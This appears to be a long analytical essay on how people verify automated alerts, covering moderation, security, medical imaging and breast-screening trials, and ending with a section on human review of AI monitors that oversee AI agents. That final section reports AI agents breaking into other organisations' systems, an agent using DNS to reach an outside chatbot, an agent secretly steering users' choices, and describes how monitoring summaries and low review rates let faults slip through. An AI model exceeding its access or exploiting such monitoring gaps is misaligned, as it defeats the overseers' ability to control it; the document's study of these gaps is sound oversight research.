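In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional content moderators at Snapchat each judged whether 2,400 posts broke a platform's rules. A system had supposedly reported all the posts as hateful. A third of the posts appeared alone, a third came with the text of the rule the post was said to break, and a third had coloured marks showing which words broke the rule and how. In a post that compared immigrants to parasites, for instance, the marks would show the target and the words that made the dehumanising comparison.

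The moderators averaged about 18 seconds a post. The marks reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which saves about 22 minutes per thousand posts. That is a small gain for one person but adds up on a large platform. The text of the rule saved no time. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the marks, 13 didn't change and three became slower. All three had started the experiment with the marked posts, when they were still getting used to the material.

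Neither kind of detail changed accuracy. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth were hateful but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators did no worse on these posts with the explanations than without them. Each version produced about 2,000 verdicts on harmless posts, so a large effect would probably have been visible. The result contrasts with an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which wrong explanations led crowdworkers to abandon correct judgements about hate speech.

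Snapchat's moderators know the rules by heart and can read a whole post in seconds, so an explanation is unlikely to mislead them. After the experiment, 12% said they had ignored the text of the rule, and 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt.

People wrote and checked the explanations in this experiment because the best published model at the time was too inaccurate, scoring about 53 out of 100. A platform using such a model would have shown its moderators many more wrong marks.

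*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) used descriptions written by a model. Software projects often fix security flaws without announcing the fixes, so companies that use the software don't know to update quickly. The monitor in this study reads each change to a program and raises an alert if the change seems to fix a flaw. It can also write a sentence that gives the type of flaw, its cause, how an attacker could use it and the harm that would result.

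Ten students with some software work experience judged six alerts, two of which were false. Five students saw only the alerts, and five also saw the descriptions.

| | Alert only | With description |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on correct alerts | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Right verdicts on false alerts | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean time on correct alerts | 127 s | 106 s |
| Mean time on false alerts | 139 s | 148 s |

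Sun and colleagues conclude that descriptions help people with correct alerts but confuse them and slow them down when the alert is false. This fits the idea that refuting an argument for a false alert takes effort. However, the conclusion rests on a nine-second difference between two groups of five people on two alerts, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. If anything, people gave slightly better verdicts on false alerts when they had the descriptions.

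The descriptions were a weak test of whether detail helps, because most were too general. Five of the six gave poor checking of users' input as the cause of the flaw, including the one for a false alert about OkHttp, a networking program. This would help a student by suggesting they look for a new input check in the code, but it would also fit a great many other alerts. CodeBERT, the model that wrote the descriptions, is small and several years old. A current model could probably name the exact line and what changed there, which the student could then check.

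### Showing less

More detail can also make important evidence harder to find. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that chooses which measurements, such as packet counts or message contents, to show security analysts for each network traffic alert. The assistant learned to choose by imitating programs that the researchers had trained to classify attacks.

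Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts with all the measurements on screen and four similar ones with only the measurements the assistant selected. Both versions showed how each measurement counted for or against each type of attack, but neither recommended an answer. In a third round, participants could switch between the selected measurements and the full list.

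| | All measurements | Assistant's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| Right on the false alert | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |

The selection made people faster and more accurate, and the largest gain was on the false alert. This is the only experiment described here in which changing the alert's content, in this case by removing information, clearly helped people reject false alerts.

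Each round had only one false alert, and it was different each time, so the gain may depend partly on which alert people got. The round with free switching always came last, when participants were tired. Beginners also have the most to gain from someone else's selection. An experienced analyst might already know which measurements to look at, and might want one that the assistant left out.

### Drug warnings and medical images

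Hospitals have tried adding detail to drug warnings, which doctors very often dismiss. In 2013, Jon Duke and colleagues reported a trial of warnings about pairs of drugs that can raise a patient's potassium dangerously. Some doctors got the usual warning, and others also saw the patient's latest potassium level and a measure of kidney function, which doctors need to judge the risk. The doctors who saw these values were no more likely to follow the warnings for high-risk patients. They followed fewer warnings for patients with normal values, which may have been sensible.

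Severity levels, like the graded alarms described earlier, had more effect on behaviour. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital that sorted drug interaction warnings by severity with one that showed them all the same way. Doctors at the hospital with severity levels followed more of the warnings. But that hospital didn't let doctors override the most severe warnings, so some of this compliance was compulsory. Neither study shows how often the doctors were right.

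Experiments with chest X-rays test this more directly, because researchers know the right answer. In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues gave doctors advice that appeared to come from an AI. Some of the advice came with a box around the suspicious area, and some with images of similar cases. When the advice was right, doctors were more accurate with the box than with the similar cases. When it was wrong, they did badly with either. The box showed doctors which spot to examine, but this evidently didn't lead them to reject wrong advice, perhaps because a harmless shadow on an X-ray can be hard to tell from a dangerous one.

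In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation can reveal that a model is biased. Clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure with help from models, some of which were deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Some clinicians also saw a coloured overlay on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the model, which could be irrelevant to the diagnosis when the model was biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and the overlays did little to prevent this. Such an explanation helps only if clinicians recognise that the model's reason is a bad one, and these clinicians mostly did not.

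Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts trusted a model's wrong answers more when the model explained them. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used example images to explain an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lungs, and found that medical experts approved its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. This doesn't by itself show that the explanations helped, because experts can often see a collapsed lung for themselves.

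*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews about software that estimates how far a cancer has spread. The interviews suggest that one type of explanation let readers check individual lesions and notice when the software had got one wrong, but didn't help them judge whether it had combined the lesions into the right stage. Readers could check only the part that the explanation covered, as with an alert that names one step of a record.

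The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies that tested whether explaining an AI's advice changed clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. The review also includes two studies in which explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust, the opposite of what happened with the six radiology experts. This tally gives small and large studies equal weight, but it makes a general benefit from explanations look unlikely.

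### What inspectors say they want

Inspectors' own opinions are a poor guide to which details improve their verdicts. In the second fraud experiment, the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with real explanations, although the explanations hadn't made them more accurate. They could tell the sham explanations were bad and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were about as good as before.

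*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report. They found this combination the easiest to understand and the quickest to use. But when the survey included false diagnoses, half of the physicians trusted them across the various kinds of explanation.

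*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24. The analysts were willing to accept less accurate alerts if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This makes sense if they then check the evidence, since a false alert that takes seconds to reject does little harm. It would be dangerous if they believed an alert just because its explanation looked relevant.

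In the interviews, analysts asked for a short explanation of what triggered the alert, such as a known malicious website, and for the next steps to take. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They had little use for charts showing how much each input contributed to a score, and such charts didn't help in the experiments either.

Of the 25 moderators at Snapchat, 84% preferred the marked words, which had made them faster on average, and 8% preferred the text of the rule.

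### Where the two ideas hold

If pointing to evidence helps and arguing for an alert harms, verdicts on correct and false alerts should reflect this. The table gives the comparisons that report correct and false alerts separately. For the fact-checkers, ChatGPT's verdict counts as the alert, even for people who saw only the passages and not the verdict.

| Experiment | What the detail did | Correct alerts | False alerts |
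|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, passages | Supplied evidence | Better | About the same |
| Si and colleagues, explanation | Mostly argued | Better | Worse |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, attributions | Listed what moved the score | No significant change | No significant change |
| Calabrese and colleagues, marked words | Pointed to words in the post | No change, but faster | No change |
| Calabrese and colleagues, text of the rule | Named a rule | No change | No change |
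| Sun and colleagues, descriptions | Argued and pointed | Slightly better, not significant | About the same |
| Singh and colleagues, selection | Narrowed the search | Slightly better | Better |

The fact-checking results fit both ideas best. The network alert experiment fits the idea that pointing helps, if choosing what to display counts as pointing. The chest X-ray results fit that idea only partly, because boxes on the images helped doctors when the advice was correct but didn't protect them from wrong advice.

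Feature attributions fit neither idea. They didn't improve verdicts in any of these experiments, even though they point to particular inputs, and they did no clear harm, even though they give reasons for the score. A fraud analyst who learns that a delivery address raised the score still has to find out whether the address is suspicious. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, though that view gives no reason to expect a list of useless inputs to do as well as a real one.

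The text of the rule doesn't fit either. Moderators who saw it knew that a post had been flagged as hateful but not why, and it didn't sway them even when the post was harmless.

These exceptions suggest that the effect of detail depends on what the inspector already has. The fact-checkers had no evidence until they got the passages, and the beginners with network alerts had far more measurements than they could use. In both cases the right detail greatly improved verdicts. The moderators could already see the whole post, so marking words in it saved only a little time.

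Likewise, an argument may do the most harm when the inspector has no other way to settle the question. Crowdworkers who knew nothing about Neptune could rely only on what ChatGPT told them. Expertise alone isn't enough protection, since the doctors who followed wrong advice were experts reading images that even experts can find hard. This explanation comes from comparing very different experiments after the fact, so it still needs to be tested directly.

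In nearly all of these experiments, the share of alerts that were correct was also far higher than inspectors see at work. Nine in ten of the posts the moderators reviewed were hateful, four in six of the students' software alerts were correct, and ChatGPT was right about nearly four claims in five. Only the second fraud experiment used the real rate. If arguments do harm mainly by persuading people to accept false alerts, these experiments would understate that harm. On the other hand, people who constantly see false alerts may stop reading the arguments.

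Doctors may have done the same with the potassium levels in Duke's trial, whose result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that pointing to the relevant data helps. The values were relevant, easy to read and already in the warning. The trial recorded what the doctors prescribed, so it can't show whether they considered the values and accepted the risk or dismissed the warning without reading it.

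## Correct alerts that readers reject: AI in breast screening

People who dismiss a correct alert often never find out that it was correct. In breast screening, the mistake can be discovered later, because a cancer that a radiologist dismissed usually keeps growing until a doctor diagnoses it. Researchers can then check whether an AI system had flagged the cancer on the earlier mammogram.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening. A next-round cancer is found at the next screening. Both are imperfect evidence of whether an earlier AI alert was correct. Some of these cancers may not have existed when the AI flagged the mammogram, in which case the alert was right only by luck. Other cancers grow so slowly that nobody ever diagnoses them, so a correct alert for one of them counts as false. But the diagnoses are normally based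 on tissue samples.

### How a flag becomes a recall

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or in some places if either of them flags it as suspicious, a panel looks again and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. German and Swedish programmes call this a consensus meeting, and British ones call it arbitration. The panel confirms the flag if it recalls the woman and rejects it if it doesn't.

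ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Swedish hospital in 2021 and 2022, added an AI system as a third reader of mammograms from nearly 55,000 women. The AI scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read the images without seeing the score. A panel then discussed every mammogram that the AI or either radiologist had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of the panel's decisions by Karin Dembrower and colleagues. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

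| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

When only the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled the woman about a third as often as when only one radiologist had flagged it. Yet the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone. When both radiologists but not the AI had flagged a mammogram, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

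These figures can't prove that the panel trusted colleagues too much and the AI too little, although it seems that way. Suppose the AI alone flags 1,000 women, and the panel recalls 46, of whom 10 have cancer. The table would look the same whether the other 954 women were all healthy or 40 of them had cancer, in which case the panel would have missed 40 of 50 cancers. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that the signs on mammograms flagged only by the AI may be less obvious to radiologists, and they planned to count the interval cancers among the dismissed cases.

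A German study suggests that recalling more of these women might not have found many more cancers straight away. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also sent every AI flag to the panel. Among 15,356 women, the AI flagged 861 cases that no radiologist had. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%), and 10 had cancer. The German study therefore found about 12 cancers per 1,000 AI-only flags, compared with 10 in Sweden, although its panel recalled almost four times the share of these women. The two studies used different AI systems and thresholds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

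The question has become more pressing at the Swedish hospital, where the AI has replaced one of the two human readers, according to an announcement by the AI's manufacturer in Imaging Technology News (2024).

### A prompt after a normal reading

Some programmes show the AI's alert to the individual reader before any panel meets. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of more than 460,000 women at 12 German screening sites. The radiologist first read the mammogram without the AI's marks. If the radiologist called it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, a feature called the safety net displayed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion, and accepted cases went to the panel.

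| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the reader had called the mammogram normal | 2,233 |
| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Panel recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women whom panels then recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would have missed these 204 cancers without the alerts. This claim may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have found some of them.

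The mark probably helped, because it showed the reader exactly where to look again. Mammograms with a safety-net alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms that the AI had neither flagged nor tagged as normal. The extra time added little to the total workload because the threshold selected only 1.5% of examinations.

The readers rejected 1,156 alerts, and panels sent home another 536 women whose alerts the readers had accepted. Eisemann and colleagues don't know how many of these decisions were wrong, and left the question to a follow-up after two to three years. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, instead of having mammograms assigned to it at random, and some used it mainly for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. So the examinations in the table may not be typical.

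### Correct flags that British panels overruled

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) includes the follow-up that the German and Swedish figures lack. The study used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, and the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They kept the first reader's original verdict and replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google, where several of the researchers work. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases under each centre's usual rules. These readers could see the boxes that the AI had drawn but not its scores.

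Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the next-round cancers, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the AI's advantage had almost disappeared, with 9% and 8% still flagged in the AI arrangement and about 6% of each with two human readers.

The panels overruled 93 correct AI flags. The original readers had found 13 of these cancers at the time, while 28 became interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The table compares these flags with the AI's other flags, using totals calculated from the paper's percentages.

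| Woman's later history | AI flags | Flags overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer found | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The panels rejected flags on women whose cancers appeared later about as often as flags on women without cancer. For these later cancers, a panel's confirmation had a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, so it did almost nothing to distinguish the two groups. The ratio was about 3.7 for cancers found at that screening, which are easier by definition because human readers had already recognised them once.

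Panels may be more likely to accept a flag when it comes from a person. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators reviewing human readers' flags upheld them for 91% of the cancers and nearly half of the cancer-free cases. But at least one person had already noticed those cancers, so they were probably more visible than the ones that only an AI had flagged.

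Not all of the 80 flags on later cancers were missed opportunities. The AI flagged about 7% of women without cancer. At the same rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the women with later cancers by chance. It also marked the wrong place on many mammograms. For 84 of the 93 overruled flags, experts had recorded where the cancer was or later appeared. The AI had correctly marked at least one cancer in 48 of these women and none in the other 36. In those 36 cases, the panel may have been right about the marked spot.

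*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* also found this problem in mammograms of women who had had breast surgery or had markers left by a biopsy. The AI gave intermediate or high scores to 10 women who later had interval cancers, but it marked the actual cancer in only three of them.

Distracting marks may also have contributed. The 93 mammograms had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all mammograms of women with cancer. Three quarters of the 93 also came with images from an earlier screening. The readers knew that the AI didn't use those images, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. Readers can check an alert by comparing old and new images, but the comparison can mislead them when a cancer grows slowly.

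The panels made these 93 mistakes while correctly overruling 2,307 flags, and the AI arrangement led to slightly fewer false recalls than the human one. Using the AI halved the number of first-stage readings but gave the panels more cases to arbitrate, 142% more at one centre and 22% more at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

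### Seeing the lesion or deferring to the AI

Panels that confirm a flag only when they can see something suspicious will overrule correct flags for cancers that people can't see. They could instead confirm flags because the AI is usually right, and would then find every cancer it flags, but their review would add nothing. They would also pass on the AI's mistakes, as in the experiments described earlier, where wrong ratings misled radiologists.

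A panel that insists on seeing the lesion can catch only the cancers its members can see once someone shows them where to look. The 204 cancers in PRAIM suggest that these include some they would not notice alone. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found no visible signs of cancer in 82 of them (69%). Even a perfectly placed box would probably not have persuaded a panel to recall those women.

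It is less clear how many cancers an AI can detect that radiologists cannot see. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2021 Swedish study by Lång and colleagues of 429 interval cancers. The AI had given its highest score to 143 of the mammograms taken before diagnosis, and radiologists could see at least minimal signs of cancer in 96 of these in hindsight. The other 47 might be cancers that only the AI could detect, but some probably received the top score by chance, because such systems typically give it to about a tenth of all mammograms.

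Radiologists may also see more with practice. Dembrower has suggested regular sessions in which radiologists revisit cases that the AI flagged, according to AuntMinnieEurope. If these sessions included cancers that panels had dismissed, radiologists might learn to recognise signs they now overlook. The sessions wouldn't help with a mammogram that contains no visible sign.

### Putting the burden of proof on rejection

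A panel can also use the AI's score as evidence without following it every time. Readers in MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, used it this way for the most suspicious mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score from the start but looked at the AI's marks only after reading the images. They had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% of scores unless the AI's finding was an obvious false positive.

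Radiologists usually need to see a reason to suspect cancer before they recall a woman. Under MASAI's instruction, they recall a woman flagged by the AI unless they see a reason to dismiss the alert, such as a harmless feature that the AI has misclassified. This review still removes some false alerts, but it also allows women to be recalled for cancers that the radiologist cannot see.

According to Knowt's *MASAI Trial*, a set of study notes on the trial's first results, radiologists recalled 189 women in this top group, and 136 of them (72%) had cancer. The top 1% of the AI group at that stage would be about 400 women, though the actual number may have been somewhat higher. Radiologists therefore seem to have dismissed more than half of these alerts despite the instruction.

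*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened by two radiologists without it, and the full results were good.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
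| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only seven more false recalls. In the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

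These results show that a programme can use AI flags to find more cancers without recalling many more healthy women. The trial tested the instruction for the top 1% together with the scores, the marks and the new division of work, so its separate effect is unknown. The interval cancer rate also combines cancers that the AI missed with any that it flagged but radiologists dismissed.

### Testing instead of judging

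When a panel can't tell from a mammogram whether an alert is correct, recalling the woman for tests can provide more evidence. But skipping the panel and recalling every woman whom the AI flags would greatly increase recalls, mostly of women without cancer. In the British study, recalling all the women whose AI alerts the panels overruled would have added 2,400 recalls and raised the recall rate from 3.9% to 9.2%. At most 93 of these women, or one in 26, would have had cancer, compared with one in five of those whom the programme recalled after arbitration. The tests might also have missed many of the 93, because some cancers were probably too small to find or not yet there.

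Automatic recall causes fewer false alarms if it applies only to very high scores. If MASAI's radiologists had recalled everyone in the top 1%, roughly 30% of those women would have had cancer, even if the extra recalls had found no cancers. That is about the same as the 28% among all recalled women in the AI group at that stage. The recall rate would have risen from 2.2% to a little under 3%.

A high threshold catches few of the missed cancers, though. Lång and colleagues estimated in 2021 that recalling the top 1% of women by AI score could reduce interval cancers by 4.7%, and recalling the top 4% by 11.2%. At the rate in the MASAI group screened without AI, 100,000 women would have about 176 interval cancers. Recalling 1,000 of the women would catch about eight of these cancers early, and recalling 4,000 would catch about 20. Radiologists would have recalled some of these women anyway,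 so the number of extra recalls would be smaller.

The best threshold may depend on what the AI has marked. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers among mammograms that the AI had flagged only for calcium deposits with a regional score below 75. A programme could stop sending such cases to the panel, but the researchers noticed this pattern after the fact, in one dataset.

A Dutch team has proposed using the AI's uncertainty to divide the work between it and radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI alone decides whether to recall a woman when it is confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it isn't. This avoids human checks that add little when the AI is confident, but it also means radiologists can't correct its confident mistakes.

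Another option is to offer further imaging to women whose mammograms look normal to radiologists but have a high AI score. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 study in which Dembrower and colleagues tested this idea on old mammograms and concluded that it could find many interval and next-round cancers earlier. In 2024, Mattie Salim and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial in which they offered MRI scans to some of the women who had a normal screening result but an AI score in the top 6.9%. The scans found cancer in about 64 of every 1,000 women scanned.

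MRI can settle some alerts that a panel can't, because it shows features that are invisible on a mammogram. But scanning 6.9% of 100,000 women would take 6,900 scans, and about 94% of them would show no cancer. MRI also produces false alarms, and the machines and the staff to run them are scarce.

A cheaper option is to invite the woman back early for another mammogram. Women in the British programme normally wait three years between mammograms. A second one after one year would show whether the suspicious spot had grown. Doing this for every woman whose flag the panels overruled would require 2,400 extra mammograms, about 5% of a full screening round. The main drawback is that an aggressive cancer would have another year to spread. Warren and colleagues mention early follow-up, further imaging and direct recall as possible remedies, but tested none of them.

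All these remedies would probably also find some cancers that would never have caused harm. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 1.4 early growths confined to the milk ducts per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 for radiologists without AI. Some of these growths never become dangerous. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI had flagged were of a type that tends to grow slowly. A biopsy can therefore confirm that an alert was correct even when the woman gains nothing from the treatment that follows.

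## Human review of alerts about AI systems

Companies that develop AI use AI agents to write code, run experiments and test new models. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Nobody could review everything these agents do, so other AI systems monitor them and people look at a small share of the alerts. A person checking one of these alerts may see only a summary of what the agent did, whereas a radiologist checking an AI's alert can see the mammogram itself.

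### What the reviewer receives

The simplest monitors produce only a score. A text classifier calculates it from the words in the agent's record, and an activation probe from numbers inside the language model that runs the agent. A developer might train a probe by comparing those numbers when the model gives false answers with those when it gives true ones.

People can't read these numbers, so a reviewer can't examine the probe's evidence directly. The reviewer has to search the record for a fault instead, and the record may show no sign of one even if the probe is right.

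A monitor that is itself a language model can write its alert in words. Suppose the agent that enters invoices has completed another 400-step record, and the reviewer receives this:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | Unauthorised access |
| Severity | High |
| Summary | "The agent could not open the supplier folder. It found a manager's password in a settings file and used it to get in." |
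| Quotation | Step 212: "I'll try the manager's login." |

A reviewer can check the quotation in seconds by searching the record for it. To check the summary, the reviewer has to read the steps it describes. The category depends on what the agent had permission to do, and the severity depends on what harm could have followed, so the reviewer may not be able to judge either from the record alone.

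### Reading the summary or the record

Now suppose that at step 9 the manager told the agent to use that login if the folder was locked. The summary and the quotation are still accurate, but the alert is false. A reviewer who reads only the alert and step 212 can't discover this. To find the permission, the reviewer might have to read all 211 earlier steps, which would take about 53 minutes at 15 seconds a step.

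A reviewer who reads only an alert's summary can judge whether the events it describes would be a fault if they happened. This helps the reviewer decide which alerts are urgent, but it doesn't verify them, because the summary is part of the alert.

A summary can also make a real fault look harmless. A reviewer who read "The agent logged in to the supplier folder and updated 40 invoices" would probably close the case, because the same summary would fit a record with nothing wrong in it. Monitors also often name the wrong step, so even a reviewer who opens the step named in the alert may clear a faulty record.

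Long records make this worse, because a model may have to summarise them in pieces and then summarise the summaries. If an important detail has a 90% chance of being kept in each round, it has a 73% chance of being kept through three. Quotations help only with the parts they quote, and they can add false confidence. The crowdworkers believed ChatGPT's wrong explanations because the explanations quoted Wikipedia.

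People who depend on an AI's account of a situation may also adopt its conclusion. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which, in 86% of cases, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. This figure should be compared with how often people choose the same options when the agent has no such instructions, since they might have picked many of them anyway.

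### How many alerts reach a person

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A language model reviews each conversation, including the agent's reasoning and commands, within about 30 minutes after it ends, and the company sends the more serious cases to a person. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 records went to people.

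An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models. Pistillo and colleagues combine figures from the report with others that Anthropic published later. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, or about 100,000 a week. Software then filters the flags, an AI model summarises the records, and people review about 50.

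| Anthropic's most-used internal platform | Per week |
|---|---|
| Transcripts (implied by the other figures) | 50 to 100 million |
| Transcripts flagged | about 100,000 |
| Transcripts reviewed by people | about 50 |

People therefore review about one in 2,000 flags and at most one in a million transcripts. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's cover only coding agents and count cases sent to people, while Anthropic's count cases people reviewed.

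The one-in-a-million figure is a poor measure of how well the system works, even though it sounds alarming. A monitor is meant to spare people from reading transcripts that have no problems, so if nearly all transcripts have none, people should read very few. The share of flags that people review is more informative, because something in the transcript triggered each flag. At Anthropic, software settles 99.95% of flags.

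If the filter removes only false alarms, nothing is lost. But if 1% of the flags were correct, that would be 1,000 correct flags a week, and people who reviewed 50 transcripts could confirm at most 5% of them, unless one review settled several flags about the same incident. The published figures don't show how often that happens.

Staff could roughly estimate how many of the dismissed flags were correct by reading a random sample. If they read 300 and found no real fault, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were correct, but there could still be nearly 1,000 correct flags a week. To rule out more than 50 a week, they would have to read about 6,000, which would take more than two years at the current pace.

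The companies don't review everything because it would take too many people. The experts who marked failed agent records for the Who&When dataset took about 27 minutes per failure. At that speed, 50 transcripts take about 22 hours, while 100,000 would occupy more than 1,100 people full-time for a week. Spending one minute on each flag's summary would still occupy about 40 people for the week, and they would be judging the summaries without seeing the records.

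The figures also leave out agents that the monitors don't cover. Anthropic's figures apply only to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in most settings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists a case from Anthropic's report in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

### Who wrote the transcript

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal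 use had switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody could find the traffic without going back to the raw transcripts.

After discovering the problem, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during that period for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 (63%) came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.

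A safety tester and a would-be attacker can ask a model the same question about a pathogen, so a reviewer may not be able to tell them apart by reading the transcript more carefully, but can do so with a list of who was working on which test. In terms of the conditions for verification described earlier, knowing who wrote the question often distinguishes a fault from its innocent explanation when the transcript doesn't. Including the team's name in the alert would therefore help the reviewer more than adding quotations from the conversation.

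A reviewer can dismiss an alert based on who triggered it only if that person's role rules out bad intent. The Next Web notes that Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, for example as a tester who tries to get harmful answers out of models. A reviewer who dismissed a flagged transcript because its author was a tester would have missed such an attacker. The reviewer would also need to check that the questions fitted the person's assigned work.

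The iXBT article reports that Anthropic examined 62 of the transcripts closely and found no clear malicious use. That is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it can't show how many harmful ones the search missed.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search relied on AI agents and missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident.

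Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The search caught all four known incidents, which worked a little like seeded cases. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, so the search may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

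### From a confirmed alert to a stopped agent

Confirming an alert does not by itself stop an agent. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent used DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

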